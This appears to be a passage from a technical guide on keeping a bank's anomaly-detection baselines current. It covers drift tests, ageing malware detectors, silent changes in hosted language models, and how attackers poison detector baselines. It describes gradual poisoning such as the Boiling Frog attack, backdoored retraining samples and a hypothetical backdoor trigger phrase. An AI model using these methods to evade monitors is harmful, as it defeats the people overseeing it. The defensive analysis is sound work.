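A model update also makes the baseline out of date, because the bank can't compare the new version's leaves and confidences with the old version's.

A model's decisions also affect the data it receives later. If the model refuses most students, few students appear among the approvals, so the next student it approves looks anomalous. Brokers learn which applications succeed and advise their clients accordingly. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that attackers likewise respond to the deployed model, while most methods for detecting drift assume that changes in the data are independent of the model.

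The detector can create a similar loop. Suppose the bank flags every applicant whose debt share is more than two standard deviations from the mean. If debt shares follow a bell curve, it flags 4.6 per cent of honest applicants. The bank then leaves all flagged applications out of the next baseline, which shrinks the standard deviation by 12 per cent. With the same rule and the same kind of applicants, it now flags 7.9 per cent, and 10 per cent after another renewal. To avoid this, the bank has to put flagged applications back into the baseline once a reviewer has cleared them.

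### Comparing a recent window with the reference set

The bank can look for drift by comparing a recent window of decisions, such as the past week, with the reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numeric column at a time. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\sup_z\left|F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|$$

Here $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$ is the share of reference records with a value of at most $z$, and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ is the corresponding share in the recent window. Suppose 50 per cent of reference applicants have a debt share of at most 0.30, compared with 38 per cent of recent ones, and the gap is smaller at every other value, so $D$ is 0.12. With a very large reference set and 200 recent applications, a gap above about 0.096 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With only 100 recent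 applications, the limit is 0.136 and the test raises no alarm.

The population stability index, which banks use widely, compares the shares of records that fall into a set of categories or bins. If $e_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the reference set and $a_i$ its share in the recent window, the index is

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose the bank's model can also refer a doubtful application to a loan officer. In the reference set it approved 70 per cent of applications, referred 20 per cent and refused 10 per cent. In the past month the shares were 60, 25 and 15 per cent.

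| Output | Reference | Recent | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.0154 |
| Refer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.0203 |

The products add up to an index of about 0.047. By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 means little shift and one above 0.25 means action is needed. The bank would therefore do nothing, even though refusals have risen by half. Yurdakul (2018) notes in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use these limits without considering how often they lead to a wrong conclusion.

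The index also does not account for sample size. Chance alone would produce an index of at least 0.047 about one time in five if the recent month contained 60 applications, but less than one time in a billion if it contained 1,000. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) finds that fixed limits therefore signal the need for a new model too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large, and it proposes limits that depend on sample size.

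A slow change may never be large enough in one window to stand out. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small departures over time:

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest value, $\mu$ the normal value and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the bank raises an alarm when it reaches a limit $h$. Suppose the bank normally refuses 10 per cent of each day's applications, and sets $k$ to 1 and $h$ to 8 percentage points. If it refuses 12, 13, 11, 14 and 13 per cent on five successive days, the sum is 1, 3, 3, 6 and then 8, so the alarm comes on the fifth day, even though each day's figure might have looked normal on its own. To detect a fall in refusals, the bank runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

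### How well these tests work

In an influential early comparison, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) measured how well various tests detected changes to sets of pictures of digits and everyday objects. The changes included rotating the pictures, adding noise and removing most examples of one class. The best method applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities that a trained model gave each class. Averaged over all the changes, it detected 47 per cent of shifts from 100 pictures and 79 per cent from 10,000. This method is convenient for a bank, whose log already holds the model's confidence for every decision.

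The same experiments show why a drift test cannot replace scoring individual decisions. When only 10 per cent of the pictures were altered, the test detected 25 per cent of the shifts with a sample of 100 pictures and 66 per cent with 10,000. Attacks on the bank's card payments make up 0.01 per cent of decisions, so a test on a whole window would almost certainly miss them.

A real shift can also be harmless. The test detected a difference between the standard training and test pictures of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes slanted differently, but this did not reduce the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest finding the new examples that differ most from the old ones, labeling them correctly, and checking the model's accuracy on them. A bank could give the 50 most unusual recent applications to a loan officer, who would judge them without seeing the model's answers.

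In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) studied false alarms when a bank repeats a test every day. Singh drew daily batches from an unchanging census dataset and counted the days with an alarm in a 30-day period. The population stability index used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2.

| Decisions per day | False-alarm days, stability index | False-alarm days, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
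| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Small samples explain much of this. With ten bins and no drift, chance alone gives an average index of roughly 9 divided by the number of decisions. For 50 decisions that is 0.18, just under the limit, and the index could exceed the limit in any of the dataset's 14 columns.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov figures are surprisingly low, since a test with a 5 per cent error rate should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even on a single column. With 20 independent columns, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 64 per cent a day. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of columns, but the test then misses more real shifts. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are the same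 with and without it. The pattern for the stability index is more convincing than the exact figures for the other tests.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced a known change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times. SEED and STEPD, which both monitor a model's error rate, did best overall. CUSUM's average rank varied from 5.6 to 11.9 depending on the kind of change. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones.

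A detector that monitored only the inputs ranked first when the researchers suddenly rearranged the columns, but close to last when they changed the correct answers but not the inputs. The tests of the error-rate detectors assumed that the correct answer arrives immediately after each decision. This is nearly true for card fraud, most of which customers report within weeks, but not for loans.

### How fast malware detectors age

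The best evidence on how quickly past examples lose their value comes from malware detection. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined 129,000 Android apps from three years and argued that unrealistic experiments commonly inflated published F1 scores, some as high as 0.99. Some experiments trained detectors on apps newer than the test apps, much like the shuffled logs that misled researchers about DeepLog. Others used a far larger share of malware than users encounter.

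Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10 per cent of them malicious. They trained two detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on each later month. Drebin separates good apps from bad with a simple weighted sum of features, and DeepDrebin feeds the same features to a neural network. To summarise the monthly scores, the researchers used the area under time. If $f_k$ is the F1 score in month $k$ and $N$ the number of months, it is

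$$\text{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}$$

For example, monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an area of (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. The table compares the area for each year with the detectors' F1 score when the researchers mixed all five years at random.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| All years mixed | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
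| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

How quickly a detector goes out of date depends on what it examines. A detector for Windows programs still had an area of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had 0.97, though over only ten weeks. These detectors learned what malware looks like, whereas the bank measures distance from ordinary decisions, so the figures don't apply directly to the bank. Most loan applicants have no reason to change their applications to escape detection, but fraudsters do, so the Android results are a closer comparison for them.

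*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also finds that Android detectors get clearly worse over time, and that detectors using different kinds of features increasingly disagree. *EXE-Bench* (2026) tested 30 Windows detectors on files collected five years after the training data, and most of the deep-learning models did not maintain their performance.

A detector's threshold can go out of date long before its ranking does. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a tree-based detector trained on three months of Windows files and tested on the months that followed. The area under its ROC curve never fell below 0.9986. But the threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produced 0.35 per cent in one month and 0.62 per cent in another. At a million payments a day, the higher rate would mean 6,200 false alarms instead of 1,000. With monthly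 retraining, the rate stayed between 0.03 and 0.19 per cent, except in one month when it was 0.34 per cent.

A new source of data can make a detector's thresholds out of date even when the passage of time has not. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), detection at fixed thresholds held up for nine months on files from one collection, but the same thresholds missed about half of the malware in another. The detector still ranked the files in the second collection well, so it needed only a new threshold. A bank that takes over a competitor's customers should therefore check its thresholds before it rebuilds anything.

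### Rejecting decisions unlike past ones

An ageing model still gets some decisions right, so the bank can try to set aside only those that are probably wrong. Transcend, a method for malware detectors, does this with p-values like those for the OC-score. It ranks each new app against past examples of the class the detector chose. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, Transcend rejects the decision and quarantines the app for someone to examine.

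The original test of Transcend joined two separate datasets to imitate drift. Barbero and colleagues found that the datasets differed much more than natural drift would cause, which made unusual apps easier to spot. They developed a faster successor, Transcendent, and tested it with the Drebin detector on about 259,000 apps from the same years as those in Kan and colleagues' study. Without rejection, the detector became worse than random guessing in under a year. With two of the three versions of Transcendent, the F1 score on the decisions that Transcendent kept stayed above 0.8 for two years. Over all four years, the area under time rose from 0.48 to 0.83, from 0.44 to 0.76 and from 0.48 to 0.95, depending on the version.

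Using the detector's own probabilities to reject decisions hardly helped, and in one of the three set-ups it made the kept decisions slightly worse. The comparison with past examples therefore added information that the probabilities lacked.

The drawback was an average of 26 rejected apps a day, roughly a fifth of all the apps tested. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can examine 80 apps a day. A bank with a few hundred loan applications a day could review a similar proportion, but nobody can review a fifth of a million card payments a day.

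The benefit is also less certain than these results suggest. Kan and colleagues tried Transcendent on almost the same collection of apps, and the area rose only from 0.50 to 0.54 for Drebin, though it rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for DeepDrebin. Such a gap suggests the result depends heavily on the features, settings and thresholds, so a bank would have to test the method on its own records.

### Hosted language models that change without notice

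If the bank rents a language model, the provider may change it without telling anyone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several possible changes, including further training, compression to save computing power, and new standing instructions. Any of these can make earlier outputs a poor baseline, even though the log's "model version" field stays the same.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several examples of changes in model behaviour. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

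Regular measurement reveals some changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly queries to 189 hosted models from ten providers over more than four months. Each time, the researchers requested a single token, a word or part of a word, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the candidates. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models. Thirty-four of the changes were in models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be more stable. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly. The changes are therefore mostly unconfirmed, and the measurements don't show how much each would have affected a user's decisions.

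### Ways to renew the baseline

The bank can choose among five ways of renewing its baseline, or combine them.

| Method | What the bank does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Keeps the same records | False alarms increase as customers change |
| Sliding window | Uses only the past 90 days, for example | Loses seasonal patterns |
| Exponential forgetting | Gives older records less weight | Admits attacks that nobody noticed |
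| Renewal after review | Adds only decisions that someone has checked | Takes time and staff |
| Replay | Runs stored inputs through the new model | Leaves the inputs as old as they were |

A fixed set of past decisions is still useful because gradual changes are easiest to see against a baseline that stays the same. A sliding window updates automatically, but if it covers 90 days, a record counts in full on its 90th day and not at all on its 91st. The window also takes in data from any attack that goes unnoticed.

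Exponential forgetting avoids the sudden cut-off. For the mean of a column, the bank updates the old mean $\mu_{t-1}$ with each day's value $x_t$:

$$\mu_t=(1-\lambda)\mu_{t-1}+\lambda x_t$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, a day's weight halves about every 69 days, and a day from a year ago counts 2.6 per cent as much as today. The bank needs to store only the current mean, so it can delete old records sooner. A nearest-neighbour detector needs the records themselves, but the bank can sample older records with lower probability when it draws the reference set.

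Renewal after review takes the most work per record, but the bank does not have to review every record. Kan and colleagues measured how different amounts of labelling affected a detector's performance over the four years. Each month they picked the apps the detector was least certain about, obtained the correct labels and retrained it.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels needed | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
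|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

With about 42 labels a month, the detectors got nearly half the improvement that labelling every app would have brought. But an expert can examine an app immediately, while a loan officer can only estimate whether a borrower will repay. A set of only uncertain cases would also represent ordinary decisions poorly, so a bank building a baseline should add some typical ones. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a similar method, MADAR, which retrains a malware detector on a mixture of representative old samples and outliers chosen with an isolation forest.

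The bank can renew the baseline on a schedule or when a test shows it is necessary. The Drift Detection Method, which *DriftGAN* (2024) summarises, tracks the model's error rate against two limits. Passing the lower limit gives a warning, and passing the higher one triggers retraining on the data collected since the warning, which leaves out most of the outdated records. A bank that doesn't yet know which decisions were wrong could track the share of refusals instead and set the two limits on the CUSUM total.

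After a model update, the quickest way to renew the baseline is to replay past inputs through the new version. Replay also separates the effect of the update from the effect of new customers. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 of last month's applications through versions 4.2 and 4.3. Version 4.3 approves 250 that version 4.2 refused and refuses 150 that version 4.2 approved, so the update alone should raise the approval rate by one percentage point. If the rate rises by four points after the release, the other three points need a different explanation.

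Replay is less exact for language models, whose answers can vary even when nothing has changed. In the comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, repeated runs of the same version gave different answers to 2.8 per cent of questions for one model and 7.0 per cent for the other. The bank should therefore also run the old version twice, measure how often its answers differ, and attribute to the update only the disagreement above that rate.

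### Telling drift from an attack

Suppose alarms about loan applications triple within a week. If the cause is drift, the bank should renew its baseline, but if it is an attack, renewal would make the attack look normal. An attacker may even be shifting the baseline on purpose. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that nobody can know in advance whether a change in a data stream comes from real drift or from an attacker. The bank therefore has to look beyond the anomaly score for evidence of the cause.

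How widely the unusual applications are spread is one sign of whether they come from an attack. An advertising campaign brings in thousands of students through many branches and devices, whereas an attack often comes from a few accounts. But an attacker can use stolen accounts all over the country, and an honest broker may send 300 unusual applications from one address.

The bank can also keep a fixed set of test applications and run them through the model every day. If the answers stay the same while alarms about live applications triple, the cause is probably the applications, not the model. If the answers change, someone has altered the model or the software around it. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies this idea to hosted language models, keeping the same prompts even after the model changes.

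A fixed set of test applications can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change was hostile. It can also miss a hostile change. If someone has planted a backdoor triggered by the phrase "for a blue garden shed", the model will answer all the test applications as before unless one of them contains that phrase.

Later outcomes are the most direct evidence. If the unusual applicants repay their loans at the normal rate, they were probably honest, but if many of them never make a payment, fraud is likely. The bank may have to wait months for this evidence, and it gets none about the applicants it refused. A rise in defaults also does not prove an attack, because more honest borrowers default in a recession.

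Drift and an attack can also happen together. The bank has good reason to add students to its baseline if the new applicants come from many places, the test applications get the same answers as before, and the marketing department confirms that it has advertised at universities. But a fraudster who has heard about the campaign can pose as a student in the same week. The bank can limit this risk by running the old baseline alongside the new one for a few months and asking a loan officer to check the largest loans that look ordinary only under the new one.

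## How an attacker can corrupt the baseline, and what limits the damage

If nobody notices the fraudster who poses as a student, he gets the loan and the bank adds his application to the baseline along with those of the real students. The next application like it then gets a lower anomaly score. An attacker who does this deliberately, to make his later attacks look normal, is poisoning the baseline.

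### Two ways into the baseline

An intruder can change records the bank has already stored, or an outsider can send the model acceptable-looking queries, which the bank then stores. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) describes this as the difference between permission to write and permission only to append.

An attacker who can write to the log can replace any number of records, so there is no statistical limit on the damage. Append-only storage and hash chains make this difficult, but they may not cover the files that the bank computes from the log. For example, an intruder who doubles the stored threshold changes the baseline without altering any records. The bank can check for this by regularly recomputing the baseline from the log and comparing it with the version in use.

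An attacker can add entries to the log without breaking in. Microsoft warned in 2019 that attackers don't need to compromise a dataset if they are free to contribute to it, and that malicious data which starts with low confidence can become trusted over time if its format is correct and there is enough of it. The warning was about training data, but it also applies to a baseline that the bank renews from its log. Suppose the threshold is 3.0 and a hostile application scores 2.9. It raises no alarm, so it enters the reference set. A second application, slightly further out in the same direction, would have scored 3.3 the month before. Now it is only 0.4 from the first, so it enters too, and tamper-evident storage can't exclude either one.

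### How far hostile records can move a mean

The possible damage is easiest to calculate when the baseline is just a mean and a radius. The bank computes the mean of $n$ past decisions, accepts any new decision within a distance $r$ of it, and raises an alarm about any other. Each accepted decision updates the mean, while $r$ stays fixed. In the worst case, the attacker knows the baseline exactly and sends every record from then on.

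An accepted record is at most $r$ from the mean, so adding it to $n$ others moves the mean by at most $r/(n+1)$. The next record can move it by at most $r/(n+2)$, because the set has grown. After $i$ hostile records, the total shift is at most

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+i}\right)\le r\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

If the baseline starts with 1,000 records, an attacker needs to add about 19,100 more to move the mean by $3r$. Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006 that the number of records needed grows exponentially with the distance, and Kloft and Laskov confirmed this with their own proof.

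As old records accumulate, they make the mean harder for an attacker to move. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, points out that they also make the baseline less able to adapt to legitimate changes.

If the bank keeps only $n$ records, each new one replaces another and the mean stays as easy to move as before. Kloft and Laskov first analyse a rule that removes one record's worth of the current mean for each new record. Each hostile record can then move the mean by $r/n$, so $i$ of them can move it by $ri/n$, and a shift of $3r$ takes only 3,000 hostile records. The result is the same on average if the bank removes a random record instead. Kloft and Laskov had already warned in a shorter version, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), that a proportional amount of data was enough.

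A sliding window, which drops the oldest record, can be even easier to move. Kloft and Laskov say only that a similar argument applies, but the oldest record usually dates from before the attack and lies well behind the current mean, so replacing it moves the mean by more than $r/n$. The table shows how many hostile records each rule tolerates when $n$ is 1,000. The last column adds up the replacements one by one, assuming the original records leave in random order.

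| Shift of the mean | All records kept | Average record replaced | Oldest record replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5r | 650 | 500 | 410 |
| r | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 3r | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

Replacing the record most similar to the new one preserves the variety of the set, but an attacker can still shift the baseline. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the shift grew in proportion to the number of hostile records, and with many columns it grew faster than under the average-replacement rule. When they tested the rule on real web requests with a set of 250 records, hostile records amounting to between 2 and 35 per cent of the set were enough to get 20 known attacks accepted.

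The damage also depends on how often the bank renews the baseline. If it keeps all records but renews the mean only at intervals, a single renewal can't move the mean by more than $r$, because every record it adds was within $r$ of the old mean. Nelson gives a formula for the number of hostile records needed over $T$ renewals. For a shift of $3r$ and 1,000 initial records, an attacker needs about 21,000 records with 52 renewals, 30,600 with 12 and 255,000 with four, while no number is enough with three.

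### When most of the traffic is honest

A busy bank also receives honest decisions, which pull the mean back. Suppose a share $v$ of the records is hostile, the honest ones average out at the original mean, and the bank always admits them. With a fixed memory of $n$, each hostile record pushes the mean forward by at most $r/n$. Once the mean has shifted by a distance $d$, each honest record pulls it back by $d/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $vr=(1-v)d$, so the shift settles at

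$$d=\frac{v}{1-v}\,r$$

The fraction is the number of hostile records per honest record. The shift is 0.053r if 5 per cent of the records are hostile, 0.25r at 20 per cent and r at 50 per cent. Kloft and Laskov prove that the average shift never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker's target is outside the radius by more than this limit, the attack should fail. Their paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed, but the formula and their experiments support the version given here.

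The experiments used attacks on web servers and ten days of web traffic from a German research institute. The formula predicted that an attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the attack. In simulation, the most demanding attack succeeded at 16 per cent and failed at 14.

At a million card payments a day, 5 per cent is about 50,000 payments, which would be expensive and hard to hide. A small reference set is much more vulnerable. If the bank gets 300 loan applications a day and 2 per cent come from farmers, the farmers' set grows by six honest records a day. An attacker who submits two applications a day as a farmer could eventually shift that set's mean by a third of $r$. Keeping a separate set for each group reduces false alarms about small groups but makes their baselines easier to poison.

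### When the bank rejects honest records

The limit assumes that the bank admits every honest record. In practice, as the mean shifts, some honest records on the far side fall outside the radius. The bank flags and excludes them, so they no longer pull the mean back. This increases the hostile share of the accepted records, which moves the mean further and pushes more honest records outside the radius.

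Kloft and Laskov restore a limit by capping the false-alarm rate. If the bank would reject more than a share $\alpha$ of honest records, it abandons the current mean and returns to a safe earlier one. The average shift is then at most

$$\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}\,r$$

With 5 per cent hostile records and a cap of 0.5 per cent, this comes to 0.058r, barely more than before. With a cap of 10 per cent, it is 0.17r. In their tests, a cap of 0.5 per cent did not interrupt normal operation.

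The proof assumes that honest records are spread symmetrically around the original mean along the direction of the attack. The bank also has to estimate the false-alarm rate without knowing for certain which decisions are honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new records in a cache, for 24 hours for example, until the estimate is reliable. A 24-hour wait suits card payments, but 300 loan applications a day would produce an average of only 1.5 false alarms a day at the cap, so the bank would need to wait much longer.

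The radius must also stay fixed. Kloft and Laskov keep it out of the automatic updates because attackers could otherwise poison it too. A bank that resets its threshold every week to get 200 alarms a day takes this risk, since a wave of strange but harmless payments will raise the threshold for everything else. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a similar weakness in a detector that combines what many computers have learned about which programs start which others. A participant can add rare events unrelated to the planned attack, which change the thresholds enough to affect how the detector treats the attack. One proposed defence is to detect and discard poisoned contributions before combining the rest.

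### Baselines that tolerate less than a mean

Most of the bank's detectors look for similar past records instead of measuring the distance from a mean, so an attacker can mislead them with far fewer hostile records. If a decision passes whenever it is within $r$ of its nearest neighbour, each admitted record can extend the accepted region by up to $r$. Three records can extend it by $3r$, whereas moving a mean-based region that far takes thousands. If the bank uses the distance to the 20th neighbour, the attacker needs about 60 records for the same extension. A larger reference set offers no more protection, because honest records elsewhere don't pull the accepted region back.

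*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a thesis from Purdue University, estimates the minimum number of poisoned records an attacker can expect to need against detectors including the local outlier factor. It checks the estimates on standard test datasets. A bank could use such an estimate to decide whether a detector is robust enough to rely on.

A few traces can also distort the transition table for the bank's AI agent. Eight traces in which the agent sends an e-mail directly after reading a file would raise that transition's frequency from 0.0012 to more than 1 per cent. The bank should therefore keep traces with new transitions out of the table until someone has reviewed them, even if they raised no alarm.

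### Gradual poisoning of a network detector

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied the poisoning of a detector for unusual surges of traffic in a large computer network. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the measurements vary most. In Abilene, the network they tested, four directions captured most of the variation in traffic on the links. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alarm if too much variation falls outside them.

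An attacker who plans to flood a target can send extra traffic along the same route while the detector is learning. The extra traffic increases the variation on that route, so one of the detector's normal directions tilts towards it. When the real attack comes, less of its traffic falls outside the normal directions, so the detector is less likely to flag it.

In the group's early tests, the detector missed 4 per cent of attacks when it had learned from clean data. That rate doubled when extra traffic increased the load on the affected links by an average of 4 per cent, and it rose to 24 per cent when the increase was 10 per cent.

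Because the detector was retrained every week, an attacker could also increase the extra traffic gradually, a method called the Boiling Frog attack. Each week's traffic looked much like the previous week's, and the detector had already adapted to the earlier increases. Raising the volume by 5 per cent a week for three weeks gave the attack a 50 per cent chance of going unnoticed.

Their alternative, ANTIDOTE, chooses directions using the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. For one column, this is the median of the values' distances from the column's median. Suppose five debt shares are 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34. Their mean and median are both 0.30, their standard deviation is 0.028 and their median absolute deviation is 0.02. If the last value becomes 0.90, the mean rises to 0.41 and the standard deviation to 0.245, but the median and the median absolute deviation don't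 change.

ANTIDOTE also sets its threshold using a curve with longer tails than a bell curve, because the leftover traffic contained more large values than a bell curve predicts. According to Nelson, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector on clean data, and poisoning degraded it much less. With moderate poisoning, the original detector performed close to random guessing. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all routes through the network, but it did not stop every attack.

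### What a median can and cannot prevent

A median limits how much an extreme value counts, but hostile records can still move it if there are enough of them. Suppose honest values in one column follow a bell curve and the bank accepts values within three standard deviations of the centre. If it admits all honest records and every hostile one is on the same side, the centre can shift by the following amounts:

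| Hostile share | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 standard deviations | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 2.00 | 0.97 |

The median loses this protection when half the records are hostile. A trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values, is a compromise between the mean and the median. If the bank trims 10 per cent from each end and well over 10 per cent of the records are hostile, extreme values can remain in the average.

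These methods can't distinguish an attacker from a new group of customers. If honest students make up 15 per cent of applicants, they can move the median by at most 0.22 standard deviations, the same limit that applies to fraudsters. So the bank will keep getting false alarms about the students unless it gives them their own reference set. Trimming has a similar drawback because it is likely to remove the farmers' values.

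### Poisoning a drift detector

Researchers have also tested attacks on tools that flag decisions that have drifted too far from past ones. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, trained a malware classifier and combined it with one of two drift detectors, Transcendent or CADE. Transcendent was also used in the tests on ageing malware detectors, where it reduced errors. CADE uses a neural network to compress each program's features into a short list of numbers, then measures how far that list is from the average for each class.

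The defender examined the 500 programs that had drifted the most and retrained the models on drifted samples with correct labels. A malicious program evaded the defense only if the classifier called it harmless and the drift detector left it out of those 500. The attacker added harmless programs with a hidden pattern to the retraining data, then put the same pattern in malware. Because the added programs were harmless, a reviewer can label every record correctly and still admit poisoned ones.

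With CADE, however, adding more poisoned samples sometimes made the attack less successful. CADE's network must be able to reconstruct every sample from a short list of numbers. Yang and colleagues explain that there was too little room near the average harmless program to keep many poisoned samples apart, so the network moved programs with the pattern further away. This made malware with the same pattern look more drifted. They report similar effects when they combined Transcendent with CADE's compression network.

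This is not a dependable defence, because it arises from the design of a particular network and an attacker could choose fewer samples. But it does show that results for a classifier alone can be misleading, so a bank should test poisoning against its model and detector together. The study assumed that the attacker knew a random 10 per cent of the initial training data, less than the complete knowledge assumed in the calculations for the mean.

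### Keeping hostile records out

If a baseline uses a mean, its final shift is proportional to the ratio of hostile to honest records. If a 90-day wait exposes four out of five hostile records before they enter the baseline, the limit on the shift for a 5 per cent hostile share falls from 0.053r to about 0.011r. But an attacker may prepare with records that are not fraudulent, such as small loans that are repaid, and a wait will not expose them. The wait also keeps the baseline three months out of date, so students who arrive in September continue to cause false alarms until December.

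Limiting how many records each caller can contribute forces an attacker to use more accounts to supply a large share of the baseline. In a reference set of 10,000 records with at most five per caller, an attacker needs 100 accounts to supply 5 per cent. To enforce the limit, the bank needs to know who sent each record, so it can't delete callers' identities as early as it might like. The limit also excludes legitimate records. If an honest broker who mainly serves farmers submits 300 applications, only five count, and the baseline loses useful records of farmers' applications.

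Another option is to screen new records with older baselines. Kloft and Laskov discuss a method by Cretu and colleagues that trains several small models on different parts of the data and rejects records that some of them flag as anomalous. A later version uses models from earlier periods to clean the data for the newest model. Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows the small models can poison the new one with records that all of them accept. The screening may also reject honest newcomers, who cause false alarms for the same reason.

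### Comparing with a frozen set

A frozen set of trusted records lets the bank measure the total movement in a gradual attack like the Boiling Frog. If the mean has shifted by a distance $d$, and honest customers have not changed, then the hostile share must have been at least

$$v\ge\frac{d/r}{1+d/r}$$

A total shift of 0.25r would therefore require about 20 per cent of the records to be hostile, even if no single week's movement was large enough to notice. In reality honest customers change too, and the bank can't use the formula to work out how much of the shift is due to them. But it can estimate how large an attack would have to be to cause the whole shift, which helps an investigator judge whether one is plausible.

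The bank could run the frozen baseline alongside the moving one permanently, not just for the first few months after a renewal, and act on alarms from either. Poisoning the moving baseline would then no longer hide an attack that the frozen one can detect, but all the students would keep causing alarms.

Before installing a new baseline, the bank can test it on known attacks and a fixed sample of ordinary decisions. If an attack that used to raise an alarm no longer does, a reviewer should examine the records responsible. Nelson tested a related defence for a spam filter. The defence estimates how each new message would affect the filter's accuracy and excludes those that would reduce it too much. It was very effective against some attacks, including ones that could make the filter unusable by controlling 1 per cent of its training messages. But testing every record separately takes a lot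 of computation, and many records that each do little harm can together shift the baseline a lot.

### Rolling back

If the bank discovers poisoning, it can restore an earlier baseline. Marshall and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask whether a team could trace a problem to the point where it entered the data, isolate the hostile records and return to an earlier version for retraining. The bank therefore needs to save each baseline with a list of the records that went into it. If it stores only a running mean, as exponential forgetting allows, it can't remove individual records later.

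The latest saved version of the baseline may already contain hostile records. If an attacker started in March and the bank notices in September, the bank has to restore the February version and loses six months of legitimate changes. It can recover some of them by adding back records from callers it has checked, but false alarms will rise until then.

An attacker can also exploit automatic resets. If a high false-alarm rate triggers them, the attacker can flood the bank with odd but harmless queries so that the baseline is never updated. Kloft and Laskov warn that setting the limit on false alarms too low would stop the updates almost permanently.

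### Fast and slow renewal

A baseline adapts to an attacker as quickly as it does to honest customers. Suppose the customers change suddenly and the bank accepts all their applications. With a fixed memory of 1,000 records, the mean moves halfway to its new value after about 690 applications, or just over two days at 300 a day. With 10,000 records, this takes 23 days. The shorter memory avoids weeks of false alarms, but the longer one gives the bank ten times as long to notice a deliberate shift.

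In the calculation with honest traffic, how far the attacker can eventually move the mean depends on the hostile share, not on the length of the memory. Slow renewal is therefore useful only if the bank uses the extra time to look for hostile records. Banks discover card fraud much sooner than bad loans, so the bank can renew its baseline for payments fairly often and still remove many frauds first. The same schedule for loans would admit many fraudulent applications before the bank could recognise them.
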